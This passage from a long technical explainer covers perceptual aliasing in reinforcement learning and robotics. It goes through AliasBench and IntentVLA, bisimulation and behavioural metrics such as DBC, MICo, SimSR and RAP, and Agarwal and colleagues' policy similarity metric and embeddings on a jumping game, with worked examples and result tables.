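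O(o | s) is hard to specify for camera images because someone would have to give a probability for every picture that each state could produce. Schäfers and colleagues instead train an image classifier to estimate the visible part of the state, such as the colour of the light, and use its probabilities in the update. They report that this outperformed existing methods that learn directly from images to actions, and that it was more robust to corrupted images when it also took account of the classifier's uncertainty. Their tests used complicated images but few states and actions, and the method requires known transition probabilities. Most robots have to deal with many states and actions, and their transition probabilities are unknown.

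### The same frame under different goals

A goal is also a hidden fact if the agent doesn't receive it. When a policy receives the goal g as a second input, like the turning command for the car at the intersection, it chooses actions with probabilities π(a | o, g). Similarity then applies to pairs of observation and goal, so the agent should not copy an action between identical frames with different goals. The simple lookup method that did well on LIBERO avoided such copying by searching only the demonstrations of the instructed task.

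Someone can usually state the goal once, at the start, whereas the agent has to record the past as it goes along. But the two can be hard to separate. Lian and colleagues, who built the AliasBench tests, give the example of a robot told to put a phone on "the other stand". Once the robot is holding the phone in mid-air, the image and the instruction don't identify the target unless the robot also knows where it picked the phone up.

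Sometimes the robot chooses the goal itself. Lian and colleagues had a real two-armed robot put four snacks into a bag. It could start with any snack, but once it had started toward one, it had to keep going for that one. Many current robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, then take a new observation and predict the next chunk. A policy that sees only the current frame may head for one snack in the first chunk and a different one in the next.

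The chance of such a switch is easy to calculate. Let p(z) be the probability that a chunk follows intention z, and p′(z) the probability that the next chunk does. If the policy draws the two independently, they differ with probability

1 − Σ p(z) p′(z), summed over all the intentions z.

With M equally likely intentions, this is 1 − 1/M, or one half for two intentions and three quarters for four. Each chunk may be reasonable on its own, yet the robot can waver between snacks. Remembering its recent movements helps it keep moving toward the same snack.

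### AliasBench and IntentVLA

AliasBench is a direct test of how well robot policies handle facts that have left the picture. Lian and colleagues designed its 12 tasks so that recent frames should resolve the ambiguity in the current one. The tasks fall into four groups:

- In four back-and-forth tasks, the robot moves something out and then back, as when it puts a shoe into a box and later removes it.
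- In three crossing-path tasks, the correct destination depends on where the robot picked the object up.
- In two bimanual tasks, one arm passes an object to the other, and the scene looks nearly the same for both directions of transfer.
- In three multi-goal tasks, the robot has to remember a brief cue, such as a flash under the block it should pick up or a label that it has since turned out of view.

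The nearest-neighbour test described earlier, in which 49.7% of the closest frames belonged to a different intention, used only frames from these ambiguous moments. For back-and-forth tasks, the researchers searched for neighbours within the same attempt but at least 20 frames away, because adjacent frames would have matched trivially. For the other groups, they searched across attempts. If a task has two equally common intentions, random neighbours would also disagree about half the time, so visual closeness was almost no help in predicting what came next.

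Frames with the same intention were also typically about as far apart as frames with different intentions. In every task, the two typical distances differed by less than 0.003 in cosine distance, which measures the angle between two representations and ranges from 0 to 2.

The researchers then trained several policies on 100 demonstrations of each task. The table gives their success rates in percent.

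| What the policy used | All 12 tasks | Crossing-path | Back-and-forth | Multi-goal | Bimanual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 9.0 | 15.7 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Also the last four frames | 10.4 | 19.3 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| MemoryVLA | 14.9 | 22.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 4.0 |
| Also four frames spread over the last 16 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 6.0 |
| IntentVLA | 45.8 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 31.3 | 17.0 |

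Adding the last four frames barely helped. At 30 frames a second, they cover about 0.13 seconds, and a robot arm hardly moves in that time. Spreading four frames over about half a second raised success to 28.1%, so the time span mattered more than the number of frames. The researchers also tried feeding in the last eight and the last 16 frames directly, but training ran out of computer memory.

The paper's own system, IntentVLA, compresses the history before using it. A large vision-language model processes the current image and the instruction, while VGGT, a separate network originally trained to learn the geometry of scenes seen from several viewpoints, processes the previous 16 frames. IntentVLA keeps only five short lists of numbers from each frame, which describe the camera's viewpoint and the overall layout. It mixes these into the representation of the current scene, adds one summary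 of the whole history, and generates the next chunk of actions from the result. The training data has no labels for the robot's intentions, so the system learns to use the history only because this helps it predict the demonstrated actions.

This raised success to 45.8%, although the best of the simpler policies used the same half-second of history. How a system encodes the past therefore matters, as well as how far back that history goes. Lian and colleagues also measured how much successive chunks differed for the same future moments. On average, the difference was 17.6% smaller than for the policy with four spread-out frames, which fits the idea that IntentVLA switches intentions less often.

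MemoryVLA did worse than the four spread-out frames, although it was designed around memory. It stores a series of entries about what the robot has seen. When the store is full, it replaces the two most similar adjacent entries with their average. Lian and colleagues suggest that this is harmful in AliasBench because entries that look alike can belong to different intentions, and averaging them removes the difference the robot needs.

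The suggestion is plausible but untested, since the researchers did not run MemoryVLA with a different merging rule. It does fit the results on SimplerEnv, a set of four simulated tasks not designed around look-alikes, where MemoryVLA succeeded almost as often as IntentVLA (71.9% of attempts versus 72.9%).

Even IntentVLA fails in more than half of all attempts on AliasBench. It completes only 17.0% of attempts at the bimanual tasks and 31.3% at the multi-goal tasks. In the multi-goal tasks, the cue may have disappeared well before the robot has to use it, and success rose with a longer window, from 27.8% with eight past frames to 31.3% with 16 and 35.9% with 24. Success at the bimanual tasks did not rise steadily, at 12.9%, 17.0% and 16.4% for the same three windows.

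It is hard to tell how much of the remaining failure comes from missing information, because handing a long roller from one arm to the other may itself be difficult. No policy in the comparison received the correct intention as an input, so the results do not distinguish robots that chose the wrong continuation from robots that chose the right one but executed it badly.

The test with real snacks was also far from solved. IntentVLA bagged an average of 1.86 of the four snacks, compared with 1.20 for the policy that saw only the current frame. It bagged all four in 3 of 50 trials, while the other policy never did.

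### When more history does not help

Extra history can make a policy worse when the current frame already contains what it needs. In one SimplerEnv task, the robot has to put a spoon on a towel, and both are in plain view. The policy that saw only the current frame succeeded in 83.0% of attempts, and IntentVLA in 70.8%. Lian and colleagues think the history may have drawn attention away from the small, thin spoon. But IntentVLA raised success from 18.8% to 54.2% when the task was to stack one block on another.

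Treating look-alikes as a problem of missing information has a more basic limit. An agent that remembered everything would never confuse two states with different pasts, but it would hardly ever meet the same situation twice. It would have to decide which histories to treat as alike, much as it had to with images. Whitehead and Ballard made a related point when they called perceptual aliasing "a blessing or a curse". Merging states is useful when the differences between them don't matter, and an agent that learns from limited experience has to merge many of them.

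McCallum proposed keeping a distinction only if it changes the reward the agent can expect. Behavioural distances develop this idea by comparing the rewards and states that follow, though they usually rely on each observation revealing the current state.

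## Judging states by the rewards and states that follow

Behavioural distances treat two states as alike if similar rewards and similar states follow them, however different their images are.

*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives a simple example. An agent has to find the shortest path across a grid. An exact copy of the grid is then added above the first, and at each move the agent has a 50% chance of switching levels. This doubles the number of states, but the agent gains nothing by telling the copies apart.

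Bisimulation is a precise test for such copies. The idea comes from the theory of concurrent computer systems, and in 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to Markov decision processes, in which the agent can observe the state. Two states s and t are bisimilar if two conditions hold for every action a:

- The action earns the same reward in both states, so R(s, a) = R(t, a).
- The action leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability from s as from t.

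The second condition refers to the groups that the definition is meant to produce. An algorithm can avoid this circularity by starting with all the states in one group, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching some other group. When no more splits are possible, the states within each group are bisimilar.

In the simplified jumping game, the jump frame and its copy raised by 12 rows are bisimilar because jumping earns 1 in both and leads to matching states, while running earns 0 in both and ends the attempt. Bisimilar states also meet Whitehead and Ballard's condition for sharing a description, because the same action is best in each and has the same value.

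### From a yes-or-no test to a distance

Exact matches are rare when probabilities come from data, and the smallest mismatch puts two states into different groups. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore turned bisimulation into a distance. With the weights that Castro uses, it is

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

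For each action, the formula adds the difference in the two states' immediate rewards to the discounted difference in the states that follow. The largest of these totals is the distance between the two states, and it is zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

W is the Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of probabilities. If we picture the probabilities of the possible next states as piles of sand, W is the least work needed to turn one arrangement of piles into the other. Moving sand from state x to state y takes work equal to the amount moved times d(x, y), so moving probability between similar states takes almost no work.

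Suppose that state v gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, state u never gives any reward, and γ is 0.9. The distance between them satisfies d(u, v) = 1 + 0.9 d(u, v), so it is 10. Two other states, s and t, give no reward and have only one action, which leads to v with probability 0.50 from s and 0.51 from t, and otherwise to u. Making the two sets of probabilities match requires moving 0.01 of probability over a distance of 10, so the Wasserstein distance W is 0.1 and d(s, t) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The exact test separates s and t completely even though the distance between them is tiny.

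Since d appears on both sides of the formula, we compute it in rounds, starting with every distance at 0 and reapplying the formula each time. In the jumping game, the jump frame has ten steps left and the frame before it has eleven. Running from the jump frame earns 0 and ends the attempt, while running from the earlier frame earns 1 and the attempt continues. With γ = 0.99, the distance between these two frames is 1 after the first round, 1 + 0.99 after the second, and eventually about 10.47. The distance from the jump frame to its raised copy stays at 0, although by pixels the jump frame was closer to the frame before it than to the copy.

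### What a small distance guarantees

Ferns and colleagues proved that two states cannot differ in value by more than the distance between them. If V(s) is the value of s under the best policy, then

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

In the example with one action, V(s) is 4.50 and V(t) is 4.59, so the difference of 0.09 is as large as the theorem allows.

A similar bound holds for Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Moving probability from x to y changes the expected value of the next state by at most d(x, y) per unit moved, so the expected next values from s and t differ by at most W. Adding the difference in immediate reward gives |Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)| ≤ d(s, t).

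Now suppose that a is the best action in s, and the agent copies it in t. Then

Q(t, a) ≥ Q(s, a) − d(s, t) = V(s) − d(s, t) ≥ V(t) − 2d(s, t).

The loss from copying the action once is therefore at most twice the distance. If the agent copies at every step, always from a state within distance ε, the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Visual similarity gives no such bound unless we know how quickly the right action changes with the image.

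Ferns and colleagues derived the same expression, 2ε/(1 − γ), as a limit on the error in value when a program merges all states within ε of a chosen one. When γ = 0.99, the limit is 200ε, so the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. On a grid of 25 states, the actual errors were much smaller than the limit.

A small distance guarantees that copying an action from one state to the other loses little reward, but copying can also work well when the distance is large. If the right action earns 1 in one game and 100 in another with the same rules, the states are far apart although the agent should do the same thing in both.

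This happens in the jumping game too. Suppose the agent must jump with ten steps left in one level and, because the obstacle is farther along, with seven left in another. The distance to the obstacle and the right action are the same in both jump states, but the first level keeps giving rewards for three more steps, so the two states are about 2.77 apart.

Agarwal and colleagues found that such differences matter in the original jumping game, where the return from jumping also depends on the obstacle's position. They trained on 18 of 286 levels and tested a program that transfers actions between levels using an exact bisimulation metric. The program had access to the rewards and rules of the test levels, which a real agent would lack. When the training levels were spread widely over the possible positions, it still solved only 17.9% of the test levels, about the same as the 17.8% solved by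 an ordinary network with standard protections against overfitting.

Large distances can also arise because the formula compares actions by name. In one of Castro's examples, two states have the same value, 10K, where K is a reward, but the best action is a in the first and b in the second. The distance between them is also 10K. A variant called lax bisimulation pairs a with b and gives a distance of 0. This is sensible if the agent can translate one action into the other, but an agent that copied a from the first state would choose the wrong action in the second.

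### Following a single policy

The time needed to compute the full distance with Ferns and colleagues' method grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes the computation take at least 16 times as long. This makes the method infeasible for a game with millions of possible frames.

Castro also objected to taking the maximum over all actions. Two states may be far apart only because of an action that no sensible agent would take in either. His alternative compares what happens under one policy, π:

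d_π(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + γ W(P_π(· | s), P_π(· | t)).

Here R_π(s) is the average reward the policy earns in s, and P_π gives the probability of each next state. If neither the game nor the policy involves chance, W is the distance between the two next states. We can then follow the policy from both starting states and add up the discounted differences in reward at each step.

Castro proved that |V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ d_π(s, t), where V_π is the value under policy π. But the argument about copying actions no longer works, because d_π is computed only from what happens when the agent follows π.

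Consider two levels of the simplified jumping game with the obstacle in different places. The agent has ten steps left in each, and it must jump in the first and run in the second. The best policy earns 1 at every step in both levels, so the distance based on its rewards is 0. Yet an agent that copied "run" from the second level into the first would earn 0 and end the attempt, losing the entire value of 9.56. The full distance also compares what running earns, which is 0 in the first level and 1 in the second, so it separates the two states by 9.56, the same amount the agent would lose.

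The single-policy distance still puts the two jump states described earlier 2.77 apart, because one level takes three more steps. It therefore places a state closer to one that needs a different action than to one that needs the same action.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much using the single-policy distance hurt performance on the original game. Their agents learned by imitating the best actions, with random convolution as data augmentation, and solved 50.7% of test levels when the training levels were widely spread. Also training the encoder to match the single-policy distance lowered this to 41.4%, and a second way of training it to reflect the distance lowered it to 23.1%. In the second case, the encoder grouped states that were equally far from the start, even though they needed different actions. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the rewards in the formula with the actions, which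 gives the policy similarity metric.

The single-policy distance also depends on how good the policy is. If an untrained agent never earns any reward, every R_π is 0, and so is every distance. An encoder that matched those distances would give all states the same representation when the agent most needs to explore.

### Learning the distance from images

Castro trained a neural network to estimate the distance between two states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, built the distance into the agent's own encoder. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains the encoder so that the L1 distance between two representations equals the behavioural distance between the states.

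The agent stores its experience and repeatedly draws pairs of past moments, i and j, from it. Let zᵢ and zⱼ be the two representations, and rᵢ and rⱼ the rewards that followed. A second network predicts the next representation from the present one and the action taken. Its prediction is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, for which a version of the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula. The training loss for the pair is

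( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W )²,

where W compares the two predictions. Suppose that the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, W is 2 and γ is 0.99. The representations should then be 0.3 + 1.98 = 2.28 apart. If they are 5 apart, the loss is about 7.4, and training moves them closer together. Nothing in the loss rewards the encoder for recording clouds or wallpaper, unless these help predict rewards.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated bodies that had to walk, run or spin an object. With plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing images generally did best. When natural videos played behind the body, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. An encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running, but they note that it would not work for picking up objects, because a walking reward does not train it to represent them.

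On a simulated motorway with 20 other vehicles, DBC drove an average of 179 metres after 100,000 training steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard learning algorithm that DBC builds on, averaged 123 metres, and DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and its own next representation, averaged 107. However, DeepMDP's crashes were less severe than DBC's. The training curves came from only three runs of each method.

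Zhang and colleagues write that the closer two states are under their distance, the more likely they are to share best actions. This may often be true, but it does not follow from the bound on values that they cite. The two jumping levels are a counterexample for the single-policy distance, which DBC uses.

Later methods changed how the distance is estimated:

- DBC-normed limits the length of each representation, since bounded rewards also put a limit on behavioural distances.
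- MICo avoids the search for the cheapest way to move probability. It draws one next state for each of the two states, independently, and uses the distance between the draws.
- SimSR also uses independent draws, but takes them from a learned model. It scales every representation to length 1 and compares representations by angle.
- RAP corrects an error in comparing individual rewards instead of averages.

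Because MICo uses independent draws of the next state, it can give a state a nonzero distance from itself. Suppose that a state leads to x or y with equal probability, and that x and y are 2 apart and each is at distance 0 from itself. Two independent draws differ half the time, so their average distance is 1. The state's distance from itself is then γ, whereas the Wasserstein distance would correctly give 0.

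If a policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of two identical states, the difference between their average rewards is 0. But if we draw one reward from each state, the two differ half the time. RAP corrects for this by taking the average squared difference between such draws, here 0.5, and subtracting the variance of each state's reward, here 0.25 each, which leaves 0.

### Testing whether the distance helps

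These methods also use other training losses and network designs, so a high score may not be due to the behavioural distance. To separate these effects, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, SimSR and RAP with two baselines, SAC and DeepMDP, in 370 combinations of task and noise. In the 20 state-based tasks, the agent received measurements such as joint positions, mixed with random numbers. In the 14 pixel-based tasks, it received images with plain, photographic, video or randomly flickering backgrounds.

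They also measured directly how well each encoder ignored the noise. Let Pos be the average distance between the representations of two observations with the same underlying state but different noise, and Neg the average distance between those of two observations drawn at random. The denoising factor is

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

If Pos is 1 and Neg is 4, the factor is 3/5, or 0.6. An encoder that removes all the noise and still separates different states scores 1. An encoder whose output changes as much with the noise as with the state scores about 0.

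SimSR earned the highest rewards on most state-based tasks, and RAP did best on most pixel-based tasks. SAC and DeepMDP were strong competitors on both, although neither uses a behavioural distance. DBC did worst overall. Greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test in earlier work on these methods, were barely harder than plain ones for SAC and DeepMDP, so success on that test is weak evidence that a behavioural distance is needed.

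We can learn little about behavioural distances from RAP's lead either. Its published settings, which Luo and colleagues kept, multiply the part of its distance based on the angle between two representations by one millionth. They say this "almost disables metric learning".

SimSR's advantage came largely from two other parts of its design. One is self-prediction, which means training it to predict the next representation, as DeepMDP does. The other is normalisation, which keeps representations on a common scale. Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation to every method on six state-based tasks. Layer normalisation adjusts the average and spread of the numbers in each representation. The table shows the average scores across the tasks, out of 1,000.

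| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

Adding normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from less than half of SimSR's to about the same level, without any behavioural distance. It did not improve SimSR, which already had its own normalisation.

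The most direct test used two encoders. A SAC agent used one to act and collect experience, and the other learned from that experience through the metric loss alone. All methods therefore learned from the same kind of agent, and no other loss could have affected the second encoder. That encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only by self-prediction. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally did not raise the denoising factor.

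This is good evidence that the metric loss adds little in these tasks. But the two-encoder test covered only the six state-based tasks, so it does not settle the question for images. All the tasks also involved continuous control, mostly of moving bodies. Luo and colleagues leave games with discrete actions for later work.

### Why the theory promises more than the methods deliver

Irrelevant noise does not affect the full distance. If two observations differ only in a background that affects neither the rewards nor the body's movement, every action has the same consequences in both, so their distance is 0. Luo and colleagues proved this, but all five methods in their study build instead on the single-policy distance or MICo's version of it.

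The single-policy distance has this property only if the policy itself ignores the background. Even an optimal policy may depend on the background when two actions are equally good. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while the other gives nothing now and 1/γ at the next step. Both have a discounted return of 1. If the policy takes the first action under a clear sky and the second under clouds, the distance between two otherwise identical states is 1 + γ × 1/γ = 2. So the single-policy distance can separate states that differ only in their background, as well as merge states that need different actions.

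The methods add errors of their own. They often take rewards from stored experience that earlier policies collected, although the formula refers to the current policy. They also rely on a learned model to predict the next state.

The representation may also be unable to express the right distances. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the behavioural distance between two states can reach 100, but SimSR's angle-based distance never exceeds 2. SimSR still did very well, which is another reason to doubt that it succeeded by matching the behavioural distance accurately. *PAMD* (2026) examines this problem and argues that results depend on how the behavioural distance interacts with the distance used inside the network.

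Other recent work still uses the single-policy formula. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds it to a world model for planning, so that the planner can ignore irrelevant visual features. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses a version of it to guide what the agent explores. Any method that relies on this formula alone to decide which states need the same action still has difficulty with the jumping levels.

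Wang and colleagues' T2RD method, which did well on changed colours and backgrounds, instead uses prediction losses as a practical substitute for the full distance. The loss for predicting what follows an action replaces the Wasserstein term. Their bound on value errors applies if distances between representations approximate the bisimulation metric, which training with these losses encourages but does not guarantee. The approach is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that self-prediction filtered out noise better than the metric loss did.

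### When the observation does not reveal the state

Luo and colleagues assume that no two underlying states can produce the same observation. A perfect encoder could then always recover the state, however much noise the observation contains. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat a stack of recent frames as the complete state, and they leave partial observability to future work.

Under this assumption, a behavioural distance can place states close together when they look different but have the same consequences. The full distance can also separate two nearly identical images if a small visible detail changes what follows, as in the jumping game. The tests with changing backgrounds mostly measure the ability to group states that look different.

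Neither ability helps when two states produce identical images, as with the robot arm that moves out and back along the same path. The distance between the underlying states may be large, but the agent can't use that distance until it works out from its history which state it is in.

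## Judging states by the right action, now and later

Reward-based distances can mislead an agent in the jumping game because two levels may give the same reward for different actions, or different rewards for the same action. The agent's job is to choose actions, so comparing those directly may be better. The simplest such rule treats two states as alike if the same action is best in both. It correctly groups the jump frame with its raised copy and separates it from the frame one column earlier.

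### When sharing a best action is not enough

A state abstraction sorts states into groups so that an agent can treat each group as a single state. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five kinds of abstraction for Markov decision processes (MDPs). *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises how each kind affects agents that plan, by computing a policy from the known rules of the environment, and agents that learn from experience by Q-learning.

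| What states in a group must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards and next groups that follow each action (bisimulation) | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| The value of each action under every policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| The value of each action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
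| The best action and its value | Finds a best policy | Estimates may never settle, but the actions they favour are best |
| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

Each rule in the table merges at least as many states as the one above it. Whitehead and Ballard's condition for sharing a description corresponds to the fourth rule, and the simple rule we began with is the fifth.

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, use a two-step example to show how the fifth rule fails. We can call the two actions left and right. At the first step, left earns 0 and leads to a good state, while right earns 1 and leads to a poor one. In the good state, either action earns 3 and ends the attempt. In the poor state, right earns 1, left earns 0, and either ends the attempt. The agent should go left and then right, for a total of 3.

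Going right is a best action in both the good state and the poor one, so the rule merges them. Let V be the value the agent assigns to the merged state. Going left at the first step now seems worth 0 + V, and going right 1 + V. Right looks better whatever V is, so the agent goes right twice and earns 2. The agent can still act well once it reaches the merged state, but at the first step it can't tell which of the two original states is better to reach. Jong and Stone credit McCallum with the general point that the distinctions an agent needs to carry out the best policy may not be enough to learn it.

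In an example from Walsh and colleagues, the fifth rule merges only slightly more than the fourth but still fails. Each state in their grid has two position coordinates, plus a colour and a counter that can each take d values. The counter affects nothing, and the colour affects only the cost of changing it, which the agent has no reason to do. The third rule therefore drops the counter, and the fourth drops the colour as well. With d = 10, this reduces the number of states at each position from 100 to 10 and then to 1. The fifth rule also drops one of the position coordinates, and planning then no longer produces the best policy.

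Jong and Stone still found a way to use the fifth rule. They package each simplification as an extra action, called an option, that the agent can choose like any other. The agent ignores certain details while an option runs, but it still distinguishes all the states when deciding whether to start one. If ignoring those details leads to poor results, the agent learns to avoid that option. They tested this on a simulated taxi with 500 states, in which the passenger's destination doesn't matter until the passenger is on board.

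An agent that learns by copying correct actions avoids this failure, but the rule adds nothing for it, because the copied actions already identify which training states share a best action. In the jumping game, the rule would also group a frame one step before the jump with a frame thirty steps before it, since running is right in both. A more informative comparison would also include the right actions in the steps that follow.

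### The policy similarity metric

Agarwal and colleagues compare the best actions in two states and in the states that follow. Their policy similarity metric has the same form as the single-policy distance, with a difference in actions where the difference in rewards was:

d(x, y) = D(π\*(x), π\*(y)) + γ W(P(· | x), P(· | y)).

Here π\* is the best policy, and P gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows it. The first term, D, measures how much the policy's actions differ between x and y. For discrete actions, D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the action probabilities are the same in both states and 1 if the two states have no possible action in common under the policy. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, D is the L1 distance between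 the average actions. The second term compares the next states, as in the reward-based distances.

If the game involves no chance, we can again follow the policy from both states and add up the discounted differences, this time in actions instead of rewards.

In the jumping game, this distance is easy to work out by hand. Let γ be 0.9, and count running as the right action after the jump, even once a level has ended. Two frames that are equally far from their jumps need the same action at every step, so their distance is 0. If they are k and m steps from their jumps, with k ≠ m, the right actions differ exactly twice, once at each jump, so the distance is 0.9ᵏ + 0.9ᵐ.

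For the jump frame and the frame one step before it, the sum is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. For the frames one and three steps before the jump, it is 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629.

The metric therefore matches frames by their distance from the obstacle, even though no one specified that this distance matters. The result is the same for the raised copy, which differs from the original jump frame by 400 pixels. The metric also assigns distance 0 to the two jump states that the reward-based distances placed 2.77 apart because one level had more steps left.

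Agarwal and colleagues construct a small case in which differences in reward make the bisimulation metric place states that need the same action farther apart than states that need different actions. Two levels each take two steps. In both, action a is right at the first step and action b at the second, and nothing else earns a reward. If each right action earns 1 in the first level and 3 in the second, and γ = 0.9, the full bisimulation metric puts the two starting states 3.8 apart. But it puts the first level's starting state only 3 from the second level's second state, where the right action is different. The policy similarity metric gives 0 for the two starting states and at least 1 for the pair that needs different actions.

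### When it is safe to copy

Suppose that an agent enters a new level and, in each state, copies the best action from the closest state in a training level. At each step, we can measure how far the copied choice differs from the best one, using the total variation distance, and then add up these differences with the usual discounting. Agarwal and colleagues proved that if the agent starts in state y, and the closest training state is x, the expected total is at most

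(1 + γ) / (1 − γ) × d(x, y).

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 19 times the distance. The disagreement at any one step is at most 1, so the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 10. The bound is therefore informative only when it is below 10, which requires a distance below 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.53. The table gives the bound for several pairs, assuming no closer training state is available.

| Pair of frames | Distance | Bound on total disagreement (maximum possible: 10) |
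|---|---|---|
| Equally far from the jump | 0 | 0 |
| The jump frame and one step before | 1.9 | 36.1 |
| One step before and three steps before | 1.629 | 31.0 |
| 20 steps before and 21 steps before | 0.23 | 4.4 |

When two frames are equally far from the jump, the bound guarantees that every copied action will be right. It guarantees nothing for the next two pairs, and it is informative about neighbouring frames only when both are at least 13 steps before the jump.

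The bound also limits the number of wrong actions without measuring how much reward they lose. A single wrong action ends an attempt at the simplified jumping game, so an agent can fail while staying well within the limit of 4.4. Ferns and colleagues' bound for the full bisimulation metric limits the loss of reward. The policy similarity metric lacks that guarantee, but it is unaffected by differences in reward that don't change what the agent should do. The single-policy distance guarantees neither a limit on wrong actions nor a limit on lost reward.

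An agent can't use this copying scheme directly, because the distances depend on the best actions in the new level, which it is still trying to find. Agarwal and colleagues instead compute the metric on the training levels and use it to train an encoder. They rely on the encoder to place images from new levels near training images that need similar actions, now and later.

### From distances to a representation

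Agarwal and colleagues train the encoder by contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of matching inputs together and pushes the others apart. They adapt SimCLR, a method for images that treats two altered copies of the same picture as a match. In their version, two states match if they are close under the metric.

At each training step, they pick two training levels and follow the best policy through both. They first convert each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

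Γ(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y) / β).

The constant β sets how quickly the similarity falls as the distance grows. For each state y in one level, the closest state in the other, x, becomes its match. Let s(x, y) be the cosine of the angle between the two states' representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The loss for y is

−log [ M / (M + N) ],

where M = Γ(x, y) exp(λ s(x, y)), and N is the sum of (1 − Γ(x′, y)) exp(λ s(x′, y)) over all the other states x′ in the same level as x. The constant λ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in angle.

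Suppose λ is 2 and there are three candidates. The first matches y perfectly (Γ = 1), but its representation has a cosine of only 0.2 with that of y. The other two don't match at all (Γ = 0) and have cosines of 0.8 and 0.1. M is then about 1.49 and N about 6.17, so the loss is about 1.64. If training raises the first cosine to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.1 and −0.2, the loss falls to about 0.27.

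The factor 1 − Γ limits how much the loss pushes away states that are also close to y but aren't its chosen match. After the jump, for example, all the frames are at distance 0 from one another, so each has Γ = 1 and contributes nothing to N, and the loss doesn't push it away.

In the jumping experiments, β was 0.01, so a distance of 0.23 gives a similarity of about one in ten billion. The loss therefore treated nearly every pair as either identical or completely different, and finer differences in distance hardly mattered.

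Agarwal and colleagues call these representations policy similarity embeddings. The network learns them while it learns to act. In the jumping game, its total loss is the loss for imitating the best actions plus a multiple of the contrastive loss, and both terms train the same encoder.

### The jumping benchmark

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the original jumping game, using 286 levels that combined 26 obstacle positions with 11 floor heights. They trained the agent on 18 levels and tested it on the other 268. Each training level provides many examples of running but only one of jumping, so the agent has to learn when to jump from 18 examples.

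The experiments used three arrangements of training levels. In the wide grid, the levels are spread out, so most test levels fall between them. In the narrow grid, they are close together, so the agent has to extrapolate to obstacle positions and floor heights outside the range it has seen. In the random grid, they are chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of test levels solved, averaged over 100 runs.

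| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard protections against overfitting | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Transfer by exact bisimulation metric | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolution and single-policy reward distance | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution and policy similarity embeddings | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

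On the wide grid, adding the policy-based embeddings to data augmentation raised success from 50.7% to 87.0%, whereas adding the reward-based ones had lowered it. Success also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points instead of 24. The researchers chose their settings using unseen levels next to the wide grid's training levels and kept them for the other grids, which may favour the wide grid somewhat.

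On the narrow grid, the embeddings solved 9.3% of test levels without augmentation, slightly fewer than the standard protections did. With augmentation they solved 52.4%, but mostly levels close to the training ones. The metric determines which training frames belong together, but not where the encoder will place a frame with the obstacle in a position absent from training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failures to the poor extrapolation of neural networks.

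They also checked whether the improvement came from the metric or from the contrastive loss. They trained the encoder with every combination of two metrics and two losses, always using random convolution on the wide grid, and ran 128 trials per combination to find good settings. The other loss was a squared loss that trains the distance between two representations to match the distance under the metric, much as DBC does.

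Agents trained with the policy similarity metric solved 87.0% of test levels using the contrastive loss but only 17.5% using the squared loss. The reward-based distance did better with the squared loss (41.4%) than with the contrastive loss (23.1%). Every combination except the policy similarity metric with the contrastive loss did worse than augmentation alone.

A plot of the representations suggests why. The contrastive loss placed frames at the same distance from the obstacle close together, even when they came from different levels. The squared loss, using the same metric, did this only for the jump frames. The contrastive loss seems to enforce a metric's groupings more strictly, which is harmful when the groupings are wrong, as they were for the reward-based distance.

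### Learning which differences to ignore

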